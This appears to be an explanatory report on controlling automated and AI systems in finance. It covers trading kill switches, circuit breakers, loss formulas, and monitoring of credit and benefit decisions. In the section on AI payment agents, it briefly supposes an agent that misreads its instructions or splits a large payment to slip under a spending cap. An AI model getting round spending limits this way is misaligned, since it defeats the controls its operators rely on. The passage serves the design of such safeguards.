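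In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a more elaborate test, *Project Logos* (2026), with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models will manage portfolios in a simulated market. The BIS says the aims include comparing the models with agents that follow simple rules, finding out what makes agents act alike, and examining whether they amplify a shock. If the results show that certain designs or instructions cause herding, regulators could look for those. A simulation without herding would be less informative, because real traders might use different models or face a shock the researchers had not imagined.

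### Why regulators can't yet measure the danger

To judge whether firms are likely to sell together, a regulator would need to know which models they use, what they own and what would make them sell. Few authorities have this information. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members and published the results in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on how widely firms used AI, but only a few collected data on whether AI was making markets move together.

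Fewer than half of the authorities collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Annual data can reveal that many firms are becoming dependent on one supplier, but they are too infrequent to reveal promptly that the firms' models have started to behave alike after an update. Many authorities also receive reports of operational failures and cyberattacks, but the FSB found that those involving AI can be hard to identify. US car regulators have less difficulty with this because companies must report crashes that involve automated driving.

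Even basic survey counts can be misleading. Some firms that buy a model and modify it report it as the supplier's, while others report it as their own. Suppose eight banks use the same supplier's model, but four have modified it and call it their own. A survey would count only four banks as dependent on the supplier, although a fault in the original model could affect all eight. Many surveys are also voluntary, so firms that are careless or secretive about AI may be the least likely to answer.

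The suppliers often fall outside financial regulators' authority. Britain has a system for overseeing *critical third parties*, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators published its detailed rules in November 2024. MPs wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, but it had not designated any suppliers when Breeden wrote to the MPs in April.

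## How can losses be limited when a system acts faster than people can react?

A firm can limit the cost of a failure even if it did not foresee it. When an automated system keeps doing the wrong thing, as Knight Capital's order router did in 2012, the loss is roughly:

loss = loss per minute × minutes until the system stops

Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, or around $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router after two minutes would have kept the loss to about $20 million.

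The saving would probably have been even larger, because Knight lost its money on shares it didn't want, and a small unwanted position usually costs less per share to get rid of than a large one. If the cost per share rises in proportion to the size of the position, the total loss grows with the square of the time the system runs, and stopping it after two minutes would have limited the loss to about $1 million.

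Stopping a system takes time because someone has to notice the problem, decide what to do, and do it. According to the SEC, Knight might have avoided the loss altogether by monitoring the error emails its system sent before the market opened. Once the market opened, senior staff saw the position growing, but the router kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. Disconnecting the router before looking for the cause would have saved most of the money. But the router normally handled 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so an unnecessary shutdown would have delayed many customers' orders.

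Even if someone had reacted within a minute, $10 million would already have been lost. Firms and exchanges therefore also use automatic limits, the first of which apply before an order leaves the firm.

### Limits on orders before they reach the market

A *pre-trade control* rejects an order that is too large, is priced too far from the market, or would take the firm's total position above a limit. SEC Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires US brokers to have such controls. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires them for firms that trade by algorithm in the EU.

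| Control | US rule | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size of orders | Reject orders outside the firm's limits | Block orders outside the firm's limits on price, value and volume |
| Total exposure | Reject orders that would exceed credit or capital limits | Block orders that would endanger the firm's own risk limits |
| Repetition | Reject orders that look like duplicates | Limit the number of messages, and disable a program after a set number of repeated executions |
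| Kill switch | No explicit requirement | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Monitoring | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Raise an alert within five seconds |
| Yearly check | Review the controls; the chief executive certifies them | Assess and stress-test the systems; senior management approves the report |

Limits on single orders work well against typing errors. If a trader means to sell 1,000 shares at $50 but types $5, a limit of 10% above or below the market price will block the order. Such limits are much less useful against a program that repeats a small order. Knight Capital's unwanted trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would have blocked hardly any of them.

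To catch this kind of error, a firm has to add up the small orders and compare the total with the customer's original order. The EU markets regulator's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026) recommends this check, partly to catch programs stuck in a loop. The advice fits Knight's failure almost exactly. One part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

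Limits also fail when they don't cover every order. Knight had limited its order prices to within 9.5% of the market price, but the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. All 212 orders that set off the runaway trading were of this type. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, still finds firms that exclude some types of order from their controls, and firms with separate controls that never add up a customer's total activity, according to its *Market Access Rule*.

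The US rule does not say how high the limits should be. SEC staff have left this to each firm's "reasonable business judgment", Mondaq reports. At the average rate at which Knight's positions grew, a $100 million limit on the total position would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and a $2 billion limit after more than 13 minutes. By then, at the average rate of loss, Knight would have lost almost $140 million.

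A low limit, however, blocks more legitimate orders. Suppose a broker's software holds a pension fund's order to sell $50 million of shares for ten minutes while someone reviews it. If the price falls by 0.2% in that time, the fund loses $100,000. Firms can reduce this cost by combining two limits. A *soft block* warns the trader, who can release the order after checking it. The trader cannot override a *hard block*, which is set higher. ESMA adds that traders should not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones.

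Firms don't always follow these rules well. The US rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. In the EU, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had the controls, but their methods varied and were "not always robust".

### Automatic shutdowns and kill switches

Some controls switch off a whole program instead of rejecting one order. The EU requires a *throttle*, which disables a program after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second on average. A throttle set to stop it after 1,000 trades for any one customer order would have done so in less than two and a half minutes, even if the trades had been spread evenly over all 212 orders.

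A firm can also shut a program down when its losses cross a threshold. Knight did this for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router. Loss limits can react slowly to a runaway program, because a program that keeps buying a share pushes up the price. The shares it already holds then appear profitable, and the loss shows up only when the buying stops. Limits on positions and on the number of messages do not have this problem.

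Message limits are most likely to cause an unnecessary shutdown on the busiest days. If a firm normally sends at most 10,000 messages a minute and sets its limit at 20,000, a market panic that triples its traffic will shut it down just when its customers most want to trade. EU firms must test every year that their systems can handle twice the highest traffic of the previous six months, but the test checks only capacity, not whether the limit is set at the right level.

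A kill switch lets staff act on problems that no automatic limit covers. According to ESMA, a firm should be able to withdraw all or any of its orders at once with a single decision. The EU's five-second alerts help staff reach that decision sooner. At Knight's rate of loss, five seconds would have cost less than $1 million, but each minute of hesitation after that would have cost $10 million. Deciding in advance who may press the switch and when can reduce that hesitation.

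Exchanges provide a backup in case a firm is slow to act or has lost control of its system. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to have policies on suspending a member's access and on members' own kill switches.

A kill switch cannot undo completed trades. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. The switch can also cancel orders that the firm needs. Suppose a firm has bought $20 million of shares and is selling futures to protect itself against a fall in their price. If someone presses the switch halfway through, $10 million of the shares remain unprotected, and a 3% fall would cost the firm $300,000 on them. EU firms must therefore plan how to manage the positions that remain after a shutdown.

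Shutdowns can also harm other investors. If many firms switch off their trading programs while prices are falling, there will be fewer buyers, and prices may fall further.

### Do trading halts help?

Stopping one firm may not be enough when programs at many firms are reacting to each other. Exchanges therefore have *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in a major share index such as the S&P 500 halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it for another 15, and a 20% fall halts it for the rest of the day, according to MarketBeat (2020). Market-wide halts would not have helped with Knight, because it disrupted 154 stocks without causing a general fall.

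The main argument against halts is that traders may sell faster when they expect one. Suppose the market has fallen by 6% and an investor plans to sell later in the day. She may sell immediately because she fears that a halt at 7% will prevent her from selling later. If many investors do the same, their sales push the market down further and trigger the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

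In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model in which prices swing more violently as they approach the threshold that triggers a trading halt, making a halt more likely. Their data supported the model's predictions, but they concluded that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

China may have experienced the magnet effect in January 2016, when it began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. Both halts happened twice within four trading days, the market lost more than 10%, and the authorities suspended the system. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the short halt, investors had good reason to sell before the long one. The two lowest US thresholds are six points apart, which should weaken this incentive.

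There is little evidence from the United States, because the market-wide halt was triggered only once before 2020, in October 1997, and then on four days in March 2020, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Researchers have studied those four days closely:

| Source | Before the halt | After the halt |
|---|---|---|
| *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* | Traders held back from aggressive trading | Prices steadied, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased |
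| *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* | No clear finding on the magnet effect | Prices at first swung more and trading cost more, but investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares |
| MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy | Falls seemed to speed up near the threshold | On three of the four days, prices stayed near the 7% level for most of the day |

*Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* is the most favourable to halts, but it appears on the website of the World Federation of Exchanges, whose members have an interest in showing that their halts work. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concludes that halts help stabilise the market, despite the rougher trading right after it reopens. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy warns that it is hard to know what would have happened without a halt.

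That warning seems right. Prices may fall faster as they near a threshold because bad news is arriving, and they often calm down after an extreme fall even without intervention. We can't separate these explanations from the effect of the halts using only four days from one month of the same pandemic. The evidence slightly favours halts, provided that the thresholds are far enough apart. Their drawback is clearer, since nobody can sell shares to raise cash for at least 15 minutes.

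European exchanges set their own circuit breakers. ESMA consulted on new rules for them in July 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025). The resulting draft rules would require every exchange to have trading halts, price limits or something similar, and to publish information about them, according to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*.

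### Three ways to reduce the expected loss

A firm also has to decide how much to spend on limits and how much on preventing failures in the first place. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula for comparing them:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails on a given decision. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, A. E[S | H] is the average size of the harm when it occurs. Better testing reduces P(F), while a control that blocks wrong actions reduces P(H | F, A).

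The level of automation, from 0 to 1, is the highest of three scores, which measure how much the system decides by itself, how hard it is for people to override, and how slowly they detect its failures. So a system that people can easily override still counts as highly automated if they take weeks to notice its mistakes.

Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000 on average:

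| | Little human review | More human review |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per month | 30 | 30 |
| Share of failures that cause harm | 85% | 15% |
| Expected loss per application | $1,275 | $225 |
| Expected loss per month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

The loss per application is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 with little review, and 0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225 with more. The extra review saves $1.05 million a month, far more than its assumed cost of $100,000.

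The result depends heavily on how many failures the reviewers catch and how much each failure costs. If reviewers catch only 30% of failures because they have got used to approving what the system suggests, the expected loss is $1,050 per application. The review then saves $225,000 a month, or $125,000 after its cost. If a harmful failure costs $5,000 instead of $50,000, even the good reviewers save only $105,000, which barely covers their cost.

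The example also leaves out the good applicants whom reviewers wrongly refuse. If reviewers refuse 5% of the 970 applications that the system handled correctly, and each would have earned the lender $2,000, the lender loses another $97,000 a month, which would almost double the cost of the review.

Srivastava and Sah prove that their formula follows from its assumptions, but they do not test it on real data, and the figures in the lending example are invented. They leave testing to future work and think it would need more than 500 well-documented incidents. They also assume that a failure causes no loss if someone stops it before it does harm, and that automation does not change how often the system fails. They acknowledge that the second assumption may have been wrong at Knight, where heavy reliance on automation may have discouraged careful testing.

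Their calculation for Knight is less convincing. They treat the actual loss, which they put at $440 million, as if it were the average loss per software release. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure causes harm, and conclude that each release had about a 98% chance of failing, which one disaster can't show. If the true chance was one in 1,000, the expected loss was about $450,000 per release. That would still justify having a second technician check the installation, but perhaps not the most expensive safeguards.

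The formula is still useful for working out what each safeguard does, although kill switches don't fit neatly into it. Srivastava and Sah mainly treat a faster kill switch as reducing the probability of harm. At Knight, harm began within seconds, so a switch pressed after two minutes would have reduced the size of the harm rather than its probability. For a runaway system, the average size of the harm is roughly the loss per minute times the minutes until the system stops.

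### Limits for AI agents that can pay or trade

An AI agent with access to a bank account can fail in the same way as a trading program. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, with a limit of $1,000 per payment. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and makes a $1,000 payment every second, it will spend $3.6 million in an hour without breaking the limit. With an additional cap of $5,000 a day, the company would lose at most $35,000 before someone noticed, provided someone checks the account every week.

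The company also needs a combined cap for all its agents. If it runs 200 copies of the same agent, each with a daily cap of $5,000, a fault they all share could cost it $1 million in a day.

The agent must not be able to change or avoid the caps. Telling the agent to spend no more than $5,000 isn't enough, because an agent that misunderstands its task may also misunderstand the instruction. The cap is safer if the bank or separate payment software enforces it. The software should also add up payments to the same recipient, in case the agent splits a large payment to stay under the cap.

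A spending cap does not limit the loss if the agent can trade with borrowed money. An agent might use a $5,000 deposit to control $50,000 of shares, and would then lose $10,000 if they fell 20%. A trading agent, like a broker, therefore needs a limit on its total position.

Caps sometimes block legitimate payments. If the agent makes 1,000 payments a day and 2% exceed a $1,000 cap, someone has to approve 20, which takes less than two hours at five minutes each. Approving all 1,000 would take almost 17 hours a day, even at one minute each. The reviewers would probably start approving payments without reading them, since nearly all would be correct.

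A company can add a delay before steps that nobody can reverse, such as sending money abroad. Suppose staff would notice half of all wrong payments within an hour and 90% within a day. Holding payments for a day would then prevent 90% of the losses, but suppliers would get their money a day later. To make fewer suppliers wait, the company can delay only large payments and those to new recipients. The delay helps only if someone checks the payments before they go out. Delays are much less suitable for trading, because a decision based on current prices may be worthless an hour later.

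*Staged release* limits the losses from mistakes that appear early. Before using a trading program, an EU firm must set limits on the program's orders, its positions, and the number of securities and markets it trades. A company could likewise start an agent with a cap of $100 a day and raise it as the agent builds up a record. By the rule of three, if the agent made 300 payments without a mistake, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% go wrong. That is far too few payments to rule out a mistake that happens once in 100,000, so the company still needs a cap when it uses the agent more widely. The drawback of a slow release is that people have to keep doing most of the work in the meantime.

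Deploying a system in stages works only if the system does real work at each stage. Knight installed its new code in stages, but the exchange programme it was written for had not yet begun, so Knight could not learn from the earlier stages how the servers would handle the programme's orders.

An update can also make an agent's record less useful. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting a trading program after retraining its machine-learned parts, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. A company that replaces the model behind its payment agent should therefore lower the cap again until the new version has its own record. The company should also be able to stop the agent without the supplier's consent, as ESMA expects of firms that buy trading software.

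## How can wrong credit and benefit decisions be found sooner?

A position limit can stop a runaway trading program within seconds, but it can't catch a credit model whose mistakes look ordinary and happen one at a time. To find these mistakes, lenders and benefit agencies have to compare their decisions with ground truth, which often arrives late and sometimes never.

### Late and missing outcomes

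Suppose a lender's model approves 500 loans a month and predicts that 4% of the borrowers will default, when the true figure is 12%. If the lender waits 12 months to judge whether a loan has defaulted, it will have issued 6,000 loans before it can assess the first month's. About 720 of those borrowers will default, 480 more than predicted.

Real delays can be longer. A new borrower's creditworthiness normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent, according to *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives delays of 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for payment fraud.

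Lenders whose borrowers rarely default wait longest to judge or retrain a model, because they need a reasonable number of defaults first. To collect 100 defaults, a lender needs 250 loans if 40% of borrowers default, but more than 3,300 if 3% do. Making that many loans takes almost seven months at 500 a month, and the last of them can't be judged for another 12 months. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark built from public loan data, imitates this delay by hiding the outcomes of the most recent loans and retraining each model only as defaults come in. It reports separately how well models rank applicants after learning from fewer than 100 outcomes, from 100 to 299, and so on up to 10,000 or more. But it puts the loans in random order, so it can't test how well a model works when the economy changes.

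Selective labels are a harder problem than delay. Suppose the same lender refuses 1,000 applicants a month because its model predicts that 20% of them will default, when only 10% would. About 900 of them would have repaid, but the lender has no record of this because it never lent to them. Retraining the model may not help, because if the lender wrongly refuses almost all self-employed applicants, it will collect almost no data on how self-employed people repay.

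*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes an earlier survey that sorts prediction problems by whether outcomes arrive immediately or late, and whether all of them eventually arrive. In credit decisions, outcomes arrive late and some never arrive. However, the survey assumed that a model doesn't affect which outcomes arrive. This assumption fails for credit models, because an applicant the model refuses has no loan to repay or default on.

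Waiting helps even less with benefits than with loans. A loan is eventually repaid or not, but if an agency wrongly refuses someone a benefit, no later event shows that the refusal was wrong, so somebody has to reopen the file to find the mistake.

### Changes in who applies

A lender knows its applicants' details and scores on the day they apply, so it can at least check whether these have changed. The usual measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share when the model was built:

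PSI = sum over all bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

| Score band | Share then | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 15% | 0.104 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.248 |

According to Solozobov, many firms treat a PSI above 0.2 as a warning, so this lender should investigate. If the low band had grown only to 30% and the high band had shrunk to 20%, the PSI would have been about 0.08.

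The index takes little work to compute and can catch problems early. The OCC described banks that mailed credit offers to people with a range of scores. Borrowers in each score band repaid about as well as the model had predicted, but far more people with low scores accepted the offer than the banks had expected, so total losses were too high. The banks could have found this before the first payment was due by comparing the scores of the people who accepted with the mix they had planned for.

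A high index doesn't always mean there is a problem. The lender may have started advertising in a new region, where the model works well. With enough data, even a trivial change is statistically significant. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test found a significant change in the data, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

A low index doesn't guarantee safety either. If rents rise sharply, applicants with the same incomes and credit histories as before will get the same scores, but they will have less money left for repayments and default more often. Statisticians call this *concept drift*, a change in the link between the data a model uses about people and what those people do.

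Solozobov tested how well monitors detect such changes, using 1.37 million loans made over 11 years by Lending Club, a US online lender. He made three altered versions of the data. The first changed the applicants' details, the second changed both the details and the outcomes, and the third changed only the link between the two. Four monitors tracked the applicants' details, their scores and the model's confidence. When the details changed, their PSI rose by as much as 1.84. When only the link changed, all four monitors showed exactly zero change in every period.

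The result was certain to be zero because the monitors used only the applicants' details and the model's output, and neither had changed. For the same reason, no monitor of this type can detect pure concept drift, even with a different index or data other than Lending Club's.

Solozobov combined the monitors into one severity score and compared each period with a fixed starting period. Even without an added fault, ordinary changes over the years pushed the score to its maximum in the later periods, so an alarm based on it would have stayed on permanently. A lender could compare each month with the month before instead, but a slow change might then never cross the threshold. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and used artificial faults, so it doesn't show how often such monitors would catch a real one.

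*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding more measures also has a drawback. If a lender tracks 50 measures and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm in a given month, its staff will investigate an average of one false alarm a month.

### Estimating performance before the outcomes arrive

Some newer methods try to estimate how many mistakes a model is making, not just whether its inputs have changed. The simplest uses the model's own probabilities. If the model gives 500 borrowers an average default probability of 4%, the lender should expect 20 defaults. If riskier people start to apply and the average for 500 borrowers rises to 7%, the lender knows a year ahead to expect 35.

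The estimate is reliable only if the model is well *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 4% of borrowers given a 4% probability of default do default. In the example of the 500 monthly loans, the model predicts 4% when the true rate is 12%, so the method would forecast 20 defaults a month instead of 60 and miss the fault the lender needs to find. Solozobov's survey of the field cites work from 2024 in which this type of estimate came close to a model's true performance but failed when conditions changed severely.

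Another approach, also from 2024, is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors and raise an alarm only when the predicted errors increase. This can separate harmful changes from harmless ones, which the PSI can't do. But the second model was also trained on old outcomes, and Solozobov warns that it may go out of date along with the first.

Some companies also run one or two rival credit models on a small share of real cases and look for cases where the models disagree. As with a car's perception models, this misses any error that the models share, and models trained on lending data from the same years may share many errors.

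These methods are worth using because they need few resources and give results immediately. But I don't expect any of them to replace data on real outcomes, because they all assume that the present still resembles the past in some way.

### Early signs from the first payments

A lender can group its loans by the month it made them and count how many borrowers in each group, called a *vintage*, miss an early payment. This gives it real outcomes in less than a year. Suppose 2% of borrowers normally miss one of their first three payments, or 10 in a vintage of 500. If defaults are going to triple and early missed payments triple too, the lender will see about 30 such borrowers, which chance alone would almost never produce. It would find the problem after about three months and 1,500 loans, with 120 extra defaults instead of the 480 it would have by waiting a year.

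Borrowers who have not missed a payment also provide information. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) makes this point about delayed outcomes in general: the longer an expected event fails to happen, the less likely it becomes. Suppose a borrower has a 12% chance of defaulting within the year, two-thirds of defaulters have missed a payment by month six, and nobody else misses any. A borrower with a clean record at month six then has a chance of default of

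0.04 / (0.04 + 0.88) ≈ 4.3%

A half-finished loan is therefore much better than no evidence, and a lender that ignores it until month 12 is wasting data.

Early payments are a poor predictor of later defaults. A borrower may pay easily for a year and then default when a low introductory interest rate ends. If the lender stops tracking the loan at 12 months, it will record that loan as a success. Some missed payments also come from people who forgot, and a lender that offers struggling borrowers a payment holiday will make its figures look better.

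The lender also has to compare the number of missed payments with its forecast, not just check that people with low scores miss more payments than people with high ones. In an example from the OCC, a model is built when there are 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200. Later there are only 30, so the share of bad accounts has doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. If the same happens at every score, the model still ranks applicants correctly, so AUROC, the measure of ranking that *PaMIR* uses, would show no deterioration even though the lender's losses had doubled.

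### Approving some refused applicants at random

A lender can find wrong refusals most directly by lending to a few of the people its model would refuse. If the example lender approves a random 2% of the 1,000 applicants it would otherwise refuse each month, it will make 240 of these loans in a year. The model predicts that 48 of them will default. If only 24 do, the lender has strong evidence that the model is too strict.

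Suppose each default costs the lender $5,000 and each repaid loan earns it $1,000:

| | If the model is right (20% default) | If the model is too strict (10% default) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on defaults | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| Earnings on repaid loans | $192,000 | $216,000 |
| Result of the test | $48,000 loss | $96,000 profit |

The test costs money only if the refusals were justified, and then only a modest amount. In an experiment published in 2010, the economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman worked with a South African lender that randomly chose some of 787 refused applicants to reconsider. The loans carried an annual interest rate of about 200%, but the borrowers were better off on average than those who stayed refused, and there was some evidence that the lender made a profit. All 787 had only narrowly failed to qualify, so the result is weak evidence about applicants whom the model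 scores far below the cutoff.

A bank that tests its model by lending to some of the applicants it would refuse has to choose them at random. Banks already make exceptions for some applicants with low scores, for example because they keep large deposits with the bank. The OCC told banks to track how these *overrides* perform, which helps them judge the exceptions. But these borrowers probably repay better than the average refused applicant would, so their record would make the model seem to turn away more good borrowers than it does.

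Random approvals don't remove the delay, since the lender still has to wait to see whether these borrowers repay. They also reveal little about small groups. If 3% of refused applicants are recent immigrants, a year's test will include only about seven of them. Some people who get a loan this way will be unable to repay it, which will damage their credit records. The lender can reduce this harm by offering smaller loans or leaving out the riskiest applicants, but it will then learn less about how people handle full-sized loans, and nothing about the applicants it left out.

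A cheaper alternative is to buy data from a credit bureau on whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. This harms nobody, but the data cover only people another lender accepted, perhaps on different terms. There may be few such people if most lenders use the same model.

Random approval doesn't work for benefits, because paying a claim doesn't show whether the person was entitled to it. For a system that flags suspected fraud, the nearest equivalent is to investigate a few randomly chosen claims that it did not flag.

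### Checking a random sample by hand

An agency can also pick past decisions at random and have experienced staff decide them again. This works well for benefit decisions, because a reviewer can usually look up the relevant facts, such as someone's income in a given week.

A small sample is enough to expose a very bad system. Ten of MiDAS's fully automatic fraud findings, chosen at random, would have included nine mistakes on average. Showing that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong takes more work. An agency would have to check about 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no mistakes, which would take one person about eight weeks at an hour per decision.

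Agencies often send reviewers only the cases in which the system has low confidence. This is a sensible way to decide difficult cases, but it leaves confident errors unchecked. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* includes review budgets under which reviewers check a fixed fraction of cases, at random or in rotation, regardless of the model's output. An agency needs some reviews of this kind to estimate its overall error rate.

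Human reviewers may accept a system's decision without really checking it. From 2014, Polish employment offices used a points system, with no machine learning, to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The rate could have been this low because the system was nearly always right or because clerks never really checked its results.

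Reviewers are likely to agree with the system because agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing usually means writing an explanation. They can blame the system if they confirm a wrong accusation, but not if they clear someone who later turns out to have cheated. They are also prone to automation complacency, like the safety operators of self-driving cars.

An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by slipping in cases that it knows to be wrong. If reviewers catch only six of 20, they are missing 70% of errors, so if they correct 1% of a system's decisions, its error rate is probably over 3%. A better design is to hide the system's answer until the reviewer has reached her own. This takes longer because she has to work through the whole case, so it is more practical for a sample than for every decision.

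Even an independent reviewer can't tell whether a refused borrower would have repaid. She may also make the same mistake as the system. For example, a reviewer who sees only a claimant's income averaged over a year, as in Robodebt, can't tell that the averaging caused the error.

### Why appeals undercount errors

Collecting appeals takes an agency little effort, because the people affected do much of the work. If appeal panels suddenly reverse twice as many decisions, something has probably changed, and the agency may learn of it within weeks. But the agency can't treat the number of successful appeals as the number of mistakes.

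Appeals alone can't show how often insurers wrongly refuse treatment. The health research organisation KFF found that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of US public health insurance for older people, refused about 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the ones appealed. (The figures don't separate decisions made by software from those made by staff.) Successful appeals therefore show that about 10% of all refusals were at least partly wrong. If the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, the true figure would be 82%. It is probably somewhere in between, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal.

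People may not appeal a wrong decision because they never see it, miss the deadline, or assume that the computer must be right. They may also be too ill or too busy, or the amount may be too small to be worth the trouble. Those who get help from a lawyer or a charity appeal more often, so an error that mostly affects isolated people may produce few appeals. An agency can estimate how many wrong decisions go unappealed by reviewing a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged.

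Appeals are even less informative in lending. A refused applicant usually has no right to the loan, and trying another lender is quicker than appealing. And almost nobody complains about being given a loan that the lender should have refused.

### What the rules require

Few current rules require a lender to check its decisions against what happened afterwards:

| Rule | Who it applies to | Checking of outcomes | Status |
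|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on model risk | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Recommended | Not enforceable |
| US rule on reasons for refusing credit | Lenders | Not required | In force |
| US rule on credit scores that use age | Lenders whose scoring systems consider age | Required | In force |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI for credit scoring and benefit decisions | Monitoring of performance required | From 2 December 2027 |
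| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Federal agencies | Required on a schedule | In force |

US regulators replaced their model risk guidance for banks in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), describes comparing a model's output with real outcomes, or "outcomes analysis", as part of sound practice. It also recommends continued monitoring as products, clients and markets change. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

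The new guidance is less specific than some of what it replaced. In 1997 the OCC had told banks that they "must" revalidate their credit models regularly. It listed the reports they should produce, including ones on population stability and missed payments by vintage, and recommended that banks with many loans produce them at least quarterly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded that document. In a text on credit card lending, the FDIC (2024) had likewise told its examiners to determine whether banks compare actual with expected performance. The regulators now let the frequency and scope of monitoring depend on the model, its importance and the available data. One argument for this flexibility is that a small bank may need a year to make enough loans for a meaningful test, but it also gives examiners fewer specific standards to hold a careless bank to.

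The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. The OCC said the regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use AI. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it probably wouldn't cover a mistyped table of interest rates.

Regulation B requires US lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Lenders have 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of the decision, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary. The reasons must be the main factors that the lender actually scored. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough, according to the text of the rule quoted by BankersOnline, a website for bank staff. However, the lender doesn't have to explain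 how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant who has lived at the same address for 20 years may suspect that the lender has the wrong data, but she can't tell whether the model gives this factor too much weight.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars about these notices, including one on complex algorithms, that the agency withdrew in May 2025. The withdrawal did not repeal the regulation. A lender still can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too complicated to understand, as the law firm Krieg DeVault explains.

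Regulation B requires lenders to check outcomes in one case, when a scoring system uses an applicant's age to predict repayment. The system must be statistically sound, and the lender must revalidate it periodically. A system that ignores age doesn't have to pass this test, according to BankersOnline. Lenders could therefore leave most of the problems described here unchecked without breaking the rule.

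Another change may give lenders less reason to study their refusals. Regulation B stopped including the "effects test" on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under this test, a lender could be liable if a neutral-looking policy put a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason, even if the lender had not intended to discriminate. This gave lenders a strong reason to measure whether they refused some groups more often than others. The CFPB argues that the underlying law never allowed such a test. Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, called the change "an open invitation" to discriminate and thought courts might reject it, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*.

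The EU's AI Act goes further on monitoring. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Suppliers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how they perform throughout their lifetime. Companies and agencies that use these systems must monitor their operation, although banks can meet this duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance. The Act also requires technical files, automatic logs, and human oversight that takes account of people's tendency to trust the machine. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the start date for all these duties has been postponed to 2 December 2027.

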